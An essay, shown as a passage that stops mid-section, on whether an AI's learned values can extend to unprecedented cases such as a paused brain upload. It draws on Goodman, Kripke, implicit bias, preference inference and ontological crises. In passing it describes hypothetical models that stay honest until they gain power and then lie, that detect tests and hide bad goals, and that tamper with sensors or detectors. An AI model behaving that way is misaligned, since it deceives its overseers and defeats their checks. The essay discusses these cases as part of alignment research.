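# Does extending values to unprecedented situations require specifying them first?

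## The question and the argument behind it

Developers usually give an AI system its values by training it on human writing, people's ratings of its answers and examples of good conduct, rather than by writing those values down as a formula. The trained system tends to judge and choose mostly as the people behind the data do. Researchers disagree about how well this method can work in new situations. Some hold that it already works tolerably well in familiar situations, and that the main task left is to make the trained values hold in unfamiliar ones. Others reply that the data don't determine the right behaviour in a sufficiently new situation, so someone must first specify what the system should aim at.

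Suppose that an AI system has learned from every moral judgment people have ever recorded, and that it now manages a data centre. One of its files is an upload, a digital mind made by copying a particular person's brain. Nobody has run the upload for ten years. While paused it feels and thinks nothing, and the operator needs the space. May the system delete it? Nobody knows whether uploading is possible, but the moral question is serious. Anders Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that if uploading is possible, an emulated brain could plausibly have a mind and moral rights.

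Surgery offers something close to a precedent. Surgeons sometimes treat hard-to-reach brain aneurysms by cooling the patient until all patterned activity between neurons stops, a technique that *Killed by bad philosophy* traces back to the late 1950s. Few people would deny that killing a patient in that state is murder. But two rules explain this verdict equally well. One forbids destroying anything from which a person could resume living, and the other forbids killing a human body that is alive or that doctors could still revive. The rules give the same answer for the cooled patient, for sleepers, and for almost everyone who has lived so far, but they differ on the paused upload, which isn't a human body but from which a person could resume living. If a second copy sits on another server, the first rule also becomes ambiguous, because nobody who used it ever had to decide whether it protects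 every copy or only the last.

The record also contains some opinions about uploads. BioEdge, a bioethics site, quotes Sandberg's principle that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human, we may not do it to the matching emulation. Applying this principle to an upload paused ten years ago still requires deciding whether its biological match is the patient on the operating table or a person who has died.

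### From written values to learned ones

The older form of the difficulty is the value specification problem, which is how to state an AI's goal so that the statement picks out what people actually value. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) illustrates how such statements fail with Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures, and then have a powerful system bring about as much recognised happiness as it could. The best way to score well on that goal is to mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that smile, because the goal counts happy-looking objects regardless of their size or moral worth. Patching the goal does little good, because a system barred from building animatronics will switch to the nearest strategy that nobody has forbidden.

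Soares also describes an alternative to writing the values out. Nobody can write by hand a rule that recognises cats in video, but people can train a system to recognise them, and perhaps they could train one to recognise good outcomes too. Learned values are dispositions to judge and choose that an AI acquires from data through such training, instead of from a written formula. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies now do this. A company lists the values it wants in a document called an alignment target, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and trains the model towards them with human feedback and synthetic examples. The document is in ordinary language. It may list honesty as a value, but the training determines most of what honesty comes to mean in the model's behaviour.

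People who accept this method worry mainly about distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets later. Shifts come in degrees. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong's examples ranged from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to a change of ontology, the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world.

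Even modest extrapolation is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues trained four base models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how each run changed the model's adherence to a wider set of 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how far training on one would carry over to the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45), but still left much unpredicted. The scenarios were ordinary conflicts between values, far from cases like uploads, so if anything the result understates the difficulty.

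Researchers who think values are learnable therefore prioritize robustness, meaning that values hold under such shifts. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reported that simple interventions had made successive models behave much better in audits. He wrote that the unsolved part is aligning models so capable that people no longer understand what the models are doing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, likewise states that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that the problem remains open.

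Below, "optimists" are those who expect a system with human-like concepts to extend them to new cases about as well as people do. "Pessimists" expect learned values to fail in radically new cases, either because the data doesn't determine how to extend them correctly or because, as Soares argues in a later essay, a system's abilities will carry over to new domains but its good behaviour won't.

### The collapse argument

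Two more terms are needed. An extension is a particular way of applying a value or concept to cases beyond the examples that taught it. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well. With these, the pessimists' case goes as follows:

1. In some situations that matter, all past human judgments fit several extensions that contradict one another.
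2. The system's inductive bias then settles which extension it adopts.
3. People can trust that bias only by checking it against a statement of which extension is right.
4. To give such a statement is to specify values.
5. So extending values robustly presupposes having specified them.

The argument is named for its conclusion, that making values robust collapses into specifying them. Its first premise describes underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several rules that disagree about new cases. If J(x) is the human verdict on case x, there are rules f and g such that f(x) = g(x) = J(x) for every past case x, but f(u) ≠ g(u) for the paused upload u. Collecting more verdicts on the old kind of case will never distinguish f from g.

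*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version of this situation. The experimenters showed a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user who always preferred, for example, an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that was just and wrote informally. These choices could reflect a preference for avoiding harm or for formal writing. The experimenters then swapped the styles and had the model predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoided harm but wrote informally or one that was just but wrote formally. Across nine widely used models, the prediction followed the moral value only 30% of the time on average, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse. Explicit instructions to generalize the value helped somewhat, but not enough to reach chance.

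The models were guessing a stranger's taste from a few lines of text, not acting on values of their own, so the 30% does not predict how a trained system would treat an upload. But the experiment does show that when the examples fit more than one interpretation, inductive bias determined which one the models followed, and it favored the one the designers did not want. The experiment also shows why the premise about checking is appealing. The experimenters could score the models only because they had decided beforehand that following the value was right and following the style was wrong, and had human raters confirm which features were shallow, whereas nobody has such an answer key for the upload.

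Ordinary work on robustness assumes that the right answer is known. When a self-driving car misjudges a snowy road, any competent driver can say what it should have done. In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong argues that values are different, because engineers can test an empirical model against the world but have no ground truth against which to test a value. *Beyond the human training distribution* adds that people have a distribution of their own, the range of real and imagined situations over which they hold firm or vague preferences. Outside that range, the people who would correct the machine are also extrapolating.

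Armstrong's *Value generalisation theory of change* comes closest to making the whole argument in print. One proposal it examines is that an AI should rely on the uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human. Informing someone means picking out the details that matter, and deciding whether insect suffering is one of them is already a value judgment. Such judgments get harder as situations get stranger. According to Armstrong, defining informed feedback in a way that held in all possible futures would amount to solving alignment. Yet Armstrong proposes building systems that generalize as humans do, rather than concluding that people must write the definition first, because better generalization lets people get by with less rigorous definitions and examples. So one can grant most of the premises and still resist the conclusion, at least on one reading of it.

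One obvious objection is that the evidence leaves less open than the argument claims. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) in effect makes this objection. It argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so a system can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If so, the human record settles more new cases than a bare list of verdicts would, though it may not settle the upload case, where two structured and sensible rules compete.

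The claim about trust looks easier to challenge. People let doctors and judges decide cases that no one foresaw, without having a list of the right answers. They rely on training, a record in earlier hard cases, and a sense that the doctor or judge thinks roughly as they do. A pessimist can reply that these grounds are unavailable or misleading for a machine, but the argument then depends on evidence about machines, which the five steps alone don't provide. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* complicates both positions. Carlsmith suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept, but that people still care that it be extended in their way, which they could not describe very well. If so, the statement the pessimist wants to check against may not exist yet, though people could still recognise some extensions as plainly bad.

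### What "specify" can mean

How much the conclusion demands depends on a verb that researchers use in at least three senses.

Specifying values can mean giving an explicit formula that rates every outcome. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the idea of using human behaviour to learn such a formula, a utility function that assigns each outcome a number, and then having the AI maximize it. On this reading, the argument concludes that no one can rely on an AI in unprecedented situations until a function exists that already covers them. That conclusion would undermine most current work on learned values, and it is stronger than the premises support. Checking how a system treats paused uploads requires only a verdict on paused uploads and perhaps on a few neighbouring cases, not a ranking of every possible world.

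Specifying values can also mean naming a procedure or a judge whose verdicts will count. Soares calls the attempt to write down the nature of goodness by hand doomed, but this doesn't trouble him much because people can instead specify a process for working out what humans value. The best-known candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Programmers would then have far less to specify, since they could leave the case of the upload to the process. They would still have to specify something definite in advance, and Armstrong's difficulty with the word "informed" shows that the description of a procedure can also become unclear in new conditions.

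Specifying values can also mean giving examples to a learner one trusts to generalize from them, as teachers often do with apprentices. On this reading, the conclusion is little more than that reliable extension needs good examples and a trustworthy learner, which an optimist would readily accept. A pessimist can reasonably ask why we should trust the learner, but answering that takes evidence about the particular learner and need not involve a theory of personal identity for uploads.

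These senses of "specifying values" are easy to confuse. A reader may agree that checking a system's bias involves specifying values, when the phrase covers a handful of judgments and a trusted learner, and then think the conclusion requires the formula. The word "first" needs similar care. Carlsmith denies that people must answer the deep questions, or even be confident about which procedure would answer them, before they can build AI safely. In his view, they have to take the next few steps well.

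### Knowing values and acting on them

A separate worry, often raised alongside this one, is that an AI might know what people value and not act on it. Soares compares this to humans, who learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but kept using contraceptives. Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to extend concepts as humans would from the disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default and regards the disposition as the main concern.

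The collapse argument would apply even to an AI with no such fault. A system might want only to treat the paused upload as people would, on reflection, think right. If the human record supports two answers, it could not choose between them by goodwill alone. But a clear rule about uploads would not guarantee that a system follows it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes how a system trained on a correct specification can still learn an undesired goal and competently pursue it in new situations. So if the collapse argument is correct and specification is necessary, it may still not be sufficient.

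In practice the two questions are harder to separate, because the same experiments often serve as evidence on both. A thoughtful answer about paused uploads shows that a model can extend values in a way people find reasonable. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model would apply that extension while managing the data centre, with the operator asking for space.

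## Why past judgments do not settle a new case

Philosophers debated the first two steps of the collapse argument, underdetermination and the role of inductive bias, long before language models existed. Nelson Goodman raised underdetermination as a puzzle about evidence. In 1982 Saul Kripke drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work to raise a related puzzle about meaning.

### Grue and quus

Suppose a gemologist has examined a thousand emeralds, found every one green, and expects the next to be green too. Goodman invented a rival description of the same stones. Pick a future time t, say the start of 2040. An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. The thousand emeralds are green, and because the gemologist examined them before 2040, they are also grue. So the notebook supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well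 as "all emeralds are green". Yet for a stone first examined in 2041, one hypothesis predicts green and the other blue. (No emerald has to change colour. On the grue hypothesis, the stones nobody has examined by 2040 were blue all along.)

"Grue" cannot be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Call an object bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need a date to define ours. They would define "green", for example, as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so nothing in their form makes "green" more legitimate than "grue".

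Goodman's own solution relies on how often people have used a predicate in the past. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and when two hypotheses have the same record, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicate. This rules out grue but helps much less with the paused upload, because the two conflicting rules there use the words "person" and "human body", which are both old and have long records of use. Goodman held that if two conflicting hypotheses have equal support and neither overrides the other, we may not project either of them to new cases. If the two words are about equally entrenched, then by Goodman's standard the human record doesn't support a conclusion about the upload either way.

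It is also unclear how anyone knows which predicate is entrenched, since every past use of the word "green" would look the same if the speakers had meant grue. Dorst (2014) argues in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that facts about entrenchment are no easier to know than the facts they were supposed to replace, and that Goodman faces much the same problem as Kripke.

In Kripke's example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57. The answer is 125, but a sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. If the sceptic is right, the person should answer 5 to go on using "plus" as before.

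Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, and asked what fact about the person makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and full access to their own mind, and still finds no such fact. Having learned a general instruction for adding, such as counting two heaps together, isn't enough, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Nor is a disposition to answer 125, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would answer isn't always what they ought to answer. Simplicity might help us choose between two hypotheses about what the person meant, but the sceptic wants to know what fact those hypotheses are about.

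The two puzzles suggest different things about values. The next emerald has a definite color, but the evidence so far doesn't reveal it. Human values might likewise settle the case of the upload even though nobody can infer the answer from past judgments. Quus raises the possibility that there is no answer to infer. When surgeons in the 1950s said that killing a patient is wrong, perhaps nothing in their heads or habits determined whether "killing" covers deleting a paused upload. Kripke thought the conclusion that nobody ever means anything was "insane and intolerable", but one can reject that conclusion and still find the narrower claim about uploads plausible. If the narrower claim is true, a better learner with more data won't find the answer, because people haven't settled on one yet.

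A pessimist who uses Kripke's quus argument to dismiss learned values must dismiss specified values too. A written rule about uploads consists of words, which also have only a finite history of use. If finitely many examples can never determine what to do in a new case, then a finite statement can't either.

### A learner with two weights

Grue and quus are contrived, and it's reasonable to wonder whether anything similar happens inside a machine. A very small example shows that it can. Suppose a learner scores the moral weight of a thing as

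w_s·s + w_b·b

where s is 1 if the thing can suffer and 0 if it can't, and b is 1 if the thing is biological and 0 if it isn't. The learner has to find the weights w_s and w_b from human verdicts. In the data the two features always occur together. A person, (1,1), scores 1, and a rock, (0,0), scores 0.

The rock's score doesn't constrain the weights, and the person's score requires only that w_s + w_b = 1, which infinitely many pairs satisfy. A digital mind that can suffer but isn't biological has features (1,0). It scores 1 if the weights are (1,0), so that only suffering counts, and 0 if they are (0,1), so that only biology counts. Weights of (3,−2) also fit the data, and they would give the digital mind a score of 3, three times the person's.

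A standard way to choose is to take the weights with the lowest w_s² + w_b². Here those are (0.5, 0.5). The suffering digital mind then scores 0.5, half as much as a person, although no one in the data held that view.

Now suppose the programmer records "biological" as 2 instead of 1. The facts are the same and so are the verdicts, but the person is now (1,2) and the weights must satisfy w_s + 2w_b = 1. The smallest weights are (0.2, 0.4), and the digital mind drops to 0.2. Other ways of recording the same fact give other answers:

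| Number for "biological" | Number for "not biological" | Smallest weights (w_s, w_b) | Score of a suffering digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

In the last row, the programmer has in effect recorded "artificial" in place of "biological". Much like "green" and "grue", the two vocabularies describe the known cases equally well, but the choice between them decides the unknown case. The programmer has therefore settled a moral question by choosing how to record the cases, perhaps without noticing.

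Gradient descent, the usual training method, leads to small weights even when nobody specifies a preference for them. It adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a score of this kind, that direction is the example's list of features multiplied by the current error. With the person coded (1,1), each step therefore adds the same amount to both weights. Starting from (0,0) with a step size of 0.25, the weights go to (0.25, 0.25), then (0.375, 0.375), then (0.4375, 0.4375), approaching (0.5, 0.5). They stay on the line w_s = w_b, which passes through the origin and crosses the line of perfect fits at a right angle. The crossing point is therefore the perfect fit nearest the origin, which is the one with the smallest weights. When the person is coded (1,2), each step adds twice as much to w_b as to w_s, and the weights end up at (0.2, 0.4).

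*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) gives the general version, for problems with more features than examples. If gradient descent starts from a combination of the training examples, it reaches only other combinations of them, and the smallest perfect fit is the only perfect fit that is such a combination. Zero counts as a combination, so starting from zero leads to the smallest perfect fit. Starting elsewhere generally doesn't. For example, with the original coding, the same steps lead from (0.6, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), which gives the digital mind a score of 0.8.

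Changing the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can also change which solution it picks, as Gunasekar (2018) notes in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) gives an example. If one writes each weight as a product of two numbers and starts them all near zero, gradient descent leads, under suitable conditions, to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. With "biological" coded as 2, that solution is (0, 0.5), which assigns the digital mind a value of zero.

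The data may be unrealistically sparse, but including a tree would settle the digital mind's score only because the learner adds its two features together. Trees are biological and, most people think, can't suffer. Adding a tree, (0,1), with a score of 0 forces w_b to be 0 and w_s to be 1, so the digital mind scores 1 under any of these methods. A learner that could also multiply the features might adopt the rule s × b, which fits the person, the rock and the tree perfectly and gives the digital mind 0.

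It is less clear how much of this applies to large networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies networks with a common kind of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. For these networks, the smallest-weights solution amounts to a fit to only some of the training examples, and which ones can depend on the data, so the rule for linear learners doesn't carry over unchanged. Language models also build their own internal encodings, so no programmer chooses between 1 and 2. That makes the choice harder to see, but the network still has some encoding. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, internal activations were the better predictor, which is at least what one would expect if this encoding does much to determine how a network handles new cases.

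### Separating values from mistakes

In the two-feature example the human verdicts were correct by assumption, but real behaviour mixes what people value with the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Suppose people ignore signs of distress from a digital mind. They may think that only biological suffering matters, or they may care about all suffering and fail to recognise it in a machine. A system meant to serve them should respect their view in the first case and correct for their mistake in the second.

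Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour could ever show what comes from a person's preferences and what comes from bias. They describe a person by two parts. A reward function R measures how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all the person's rationality and bias, turns R into behaviour. This behaviour is a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann then take the easiest case for an observer, in which it already knows π completely. More observation can't help, since the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

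Even so, every reward function R fits the policy π, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π. Everitt and colleagues showed earlier that whatever an AI does in this situation, its shortfall under some candidate reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The normal response to a problem like this is Occam's razor. Of all the pairs that fit, choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three absurd pairs come out close to the simplest possible:

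- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what π prescribes in each situation, and the planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person values doing anything other than what π prescribes, and the planner greedily picks the action with the lowest reward.

The reason is fairly simple. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each absurd pair is just π with a few lines of code wrapped around it, so it can't be much more complex than π either. (This assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. One could rig a language to favour the right answer, but only by knowing the right answer.)

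A more disturbing construction starts with the planner and reward function that sensible people would endorse, with the right values and the right list of biases. It then reverses the reward function and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is longer by only a small fixed amount. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish people who want to flourish and are fairly good at it from people who want to be miserable and consistently fail.

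Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They reason that describing human bias takes a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine, and that people disagree across cultures, and sometimes with themselves, about what counts as irrational. The argument from the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't make the razor sufficient either, at least for the measures they examine.

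This problem goes beyond the familiar point that evidence never proves a theory. One could do something similar in physics by replacing the laws of nature with a "law" that produces the actual history of the universe from any starting point. A physicist could mostly ignore this, since what matters is predicting what happens. But the problem matters for an AI that is meant to help people, because all of the pairs predict the person equally well yet recommend completely different help. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences in this sense in order to satisfy them, not to improve our predictions.

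Examining a person's reasoning as well as their actions might help. In an appendix, Alice has to call or fold at poker against Bob. If she calls, she may want his money and be calculating the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging his hand by his confident manner. Her action doesn't reveal which, but the steps of her reasoning could, provided we know that what looks like an estimate of the cards really is one, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

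People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They recommend using a small set of them together with plenty of data, and hope that this would be enough. De Font-Reaulx's idea that some human values rationally generate others could be one such assumption. Writing it down would still specify something, but far less than a formula for human values would.

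### Does the argument prove too much?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from Goodman and Kripke, namely that reliably aligning a language model with human values is provably impossible. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) presents the argument for general readers. Researchers can find out what a model has learned only by observing its outputs and internal activity, and their observations cover a tiny part of the situations it could meet. For instance, no safety test has examined a model that really had power over humanity. One model might have learned to tell people the truth, and another to tell the truth until it gains such power at a particular moment and to lie from then on. All the data up to that moment would fit both models.

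Arvan set the moment at the start of 2026. That date has passed, but infinitely many later dates or other conditions could take its place. For any aligned function that seems to fit the evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it too. Arvan concludes that testing can offer only an illusion of safety and that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment. The Scientific American article applies this to written goals as well, since a model may have learned a deviant interpretation of any goal its developers give it. So Arvan's argument, if it works, does not support specifying values first. Arvan proposes treating AI systems as we treat people, with police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

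But the same reasoning applies to nearly everything people rely on. A child who has done a few hundred sums may have learned a rule that matches addition only until the child turns thirty. Every law of science has grue-like rivals that fit all experiments to date. If such rivals made trust unreasonable, nobody could reasonably trust a teacher or a bridge. Nor could anyone trust the police to deter crime, because "people respond to penalties" has a rival on which they respond only until next year. Arvan's remedy therefore depends on the kind of inference that Arvan's proof rules out.

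Arvan could answer that language models can detect when they are being tested and have strategic reasons to hide bad goals. This may be a serious danger, but it is an empirical reason to suspect a particular kind of deviant rule, and researchers can look for evidence for and against it. Goodman's puzzle gives no more reason to think that a model is waiting for power than to think that emeralds will turn out to be blue.

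The step from "more numerous" to "more probable" is also weak. Arguments of this type treat a bad outcome as likelier because there are many more bad outcomes than good ones. *counting arguments in ai safety* points out that this inference is conditional on there being no strong reason to expect a good outcome. Training can be such a reason. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which criticises a different argument, about AI systems that scheme against their developers, gives an example that is relevant to Kripke's problem. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions get even half of the remaining problems right. The network still generalised to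 problems it hadn't seen, although counting alone would have led us to expect some version of quus.

Networks generalise well even though they can represent bad rules. The same essay describes work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that did well on their training data and badly on everything else. These networks were close neighbours of the ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training somehow avoids them, and in the case the essay shows, it reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. Its inductive bias is therefore very different from drawing a function at random.

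The reply defeats the claim of provable impossibility, but it doesn't show that learned values will extend correctly to uploads, for two reasons. First, the addition network's new problems were of the same kind as its old ones, and engineers learned which methods generalise partly by scoring them against answers they had held back. For the upload, there are no known answers to score against. Second, the rival rules that training avoids are mostly ones people would also find bizarre. The two rules about the paused upload are both sensible, so a bias against bizarre rules doesn't favour either one.

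The essay's own discussion of frogs illustrates the second point. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots, since the two nearly always coincide in its pond. The essay answers that there needn't be a precise fact about this, because evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they were likely to meet. This seems right for the frog. But digital minds, if anyone builds them, would be like black dots that aren't flies. They would have only some of the features that have nearly always occurred together in past cases, and someone would then have to care which of those features our judgments were based on.

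### Correction within a shared practice

If a few hundred sums don't determine a rule, how do children learn addition? *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) notes that people go to a lot of trouble to make sure that someone is following a particular rule. They set further problems, correct the answers and ask for the working. Wittgenstein's followers go further and say that this activity is what makes an answer correct. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a machine can produce sequences that match addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

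Several writers apply this to alignment. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a user and a model may both say "fairness" but apply the word by different criteria. The mismatch becomes visible when the model changes its answer for a stated reason, such as a consideration the user had missed. If the model gives in to pressure instead, the mismatch stays hidden because the result looks like agreement. LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues more generally that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication.

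This view explains why the answer 125 is settled and the upload case isn't. Millions of people would correct anyone who answered 5, but there is no established practice for correcting a system that deletes a paused upload. The view therefore supports the first step of the collapse argument, but it fits badly with the idea that values must be stated first. Practices usually grow as people decide cases, object to one another's decisions and revise them, and any written rules get much of their meaning from that process. The view's weakness is that a community can agree and be wrong. Past societies agreed on views about who counted as a person that almost everyone now rejects, and they confidently corrected dissenters.

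### Bias without a statement

The first two steps therefore hold, in a more modest form than Arvan's. The upload case is difficult because a few sensible rules give different verdicts on it, not because infinitely many silly rules also fit the data. The data fit all of the sensible rules, so choosing among them requires something else. A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this, because a learner with no bias at all would have no basis for any verdict on a case it hadn't seen.

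This doesn't mean that anyone has to state the bias. The learner with two weights had a bias that nobody wrote down. Children have biases that their parents couldn't describe, and people were making Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions long before anyone named them. Whether a model trained on human writing picks up similar biases is an empirical matter.

People can also correct a bias without describing it. In the two-feature example, if people decide that a suffering digital mind scores 1, that one extra verdict forces the weights to be (1,0), whatever number the programmer uses for "biological", and nobody needs a theory of moral status. But suppose the learner has a third feature, which is 1 for the only copy of a mind and 0 for everything else. Every mind in the data so far, including the digital one, was the only copy. The smallest weights that fit are now 0.5 for suffering,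 0 for biology and 0.5 for being the only copy, so a duplicate of a digital mind scores 0.5. One more verdict would fix that too, if somebody noticed the need for it before the system acted.

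## When the concepts in which a value is stated stop applying

The learner with two weights could describe the digital mind using its existing features, and only how much each feature should count was unsettled. In harder cases, the old features don't fit at all. Suppose a hospital counts a patient as dead once the heart stops for good. An upload has no heart, so the rule can't be applied to it until someone decides what in an upload corresponds to a heartbeat. In the earlier notation, f(u) and g(u) have no values to compare until someone redescribes u.

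### A goal about atoms

Peter de Blanc named this problem in a 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology with a better one and its goal is no longer well defined in the new terms. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent can now predict the world better, but it can't work out how good any predicted state would be.

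One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximizing the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this solution because the builders care about the room, and the reading is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that is supposed to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide but finds it easier to interfere with the detectors.

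### Translating the goal

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Each ontology is a model with a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has a utility function U for the states of its old model, O₀, and needs one for the states of its new model, O₁.

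The method builds a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can match a new state with several old states, each with some probability. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it matches, weighted by those probabilities:

(U∘φ)(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old | new) × U(old)

The result depends on φ. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they have exactly the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should match them nearly exactly.

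To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should resemble what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The best pair of maps minimizes

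Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes that follow another. It is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if the prediction rules out something that can happen. (The sensor terms in the paper's printed formula contain an extra factor that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

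De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several different solutions. The best was this φ, where each column shows which old locations a new location matches:

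| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Utility, U∘φ** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so only the new right end has any value. The agent should therefore go and stand there. Most people would agree, and nobody had to tell the agent what "the right end" means in a longer corridor.

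The method works here because the two corridors are nearly isomorphic. It also helps that the agent's goal concerns a place with its own sensor reading. A map that matched the new right end with anything but the old one would get that reading wrong, so the sensor terms mostly determine how the right end is matched. The movement terms matter mainly for the squares in the middle, which this agent doesn't care about. An agent that valued the four old locations at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would get about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 from the same map. This is reasonable, but nobody decided that the two steps around the middle should be worth half as much as the others.

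De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but this is less true for the middle than for the ends. Translating from the new middle square and back returns to the same square only 28% of the time. The map loses the most information where the new model contains something the old one lacked.

The method also has a limit that doesn't appear in the corridor example. Because U∘φ averages the values of old states, it can never rate a new state above the best old state or below the worst. If a new technology made possible a form of suffering worse than any in the old model, this method could not represent it as worse.

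### A small case with no good answer

Suppose the old model has two states, "alive" and "dead", worth 1 and 0. A living patient responds to questions and a dead one doesn't. The agent's only action is pressing a restart button, which leaves living patients alive and dead patients dead. The new model adds a third state, a paused mind, which doesn't respond to questions but comes back to life when the agent presses the button.

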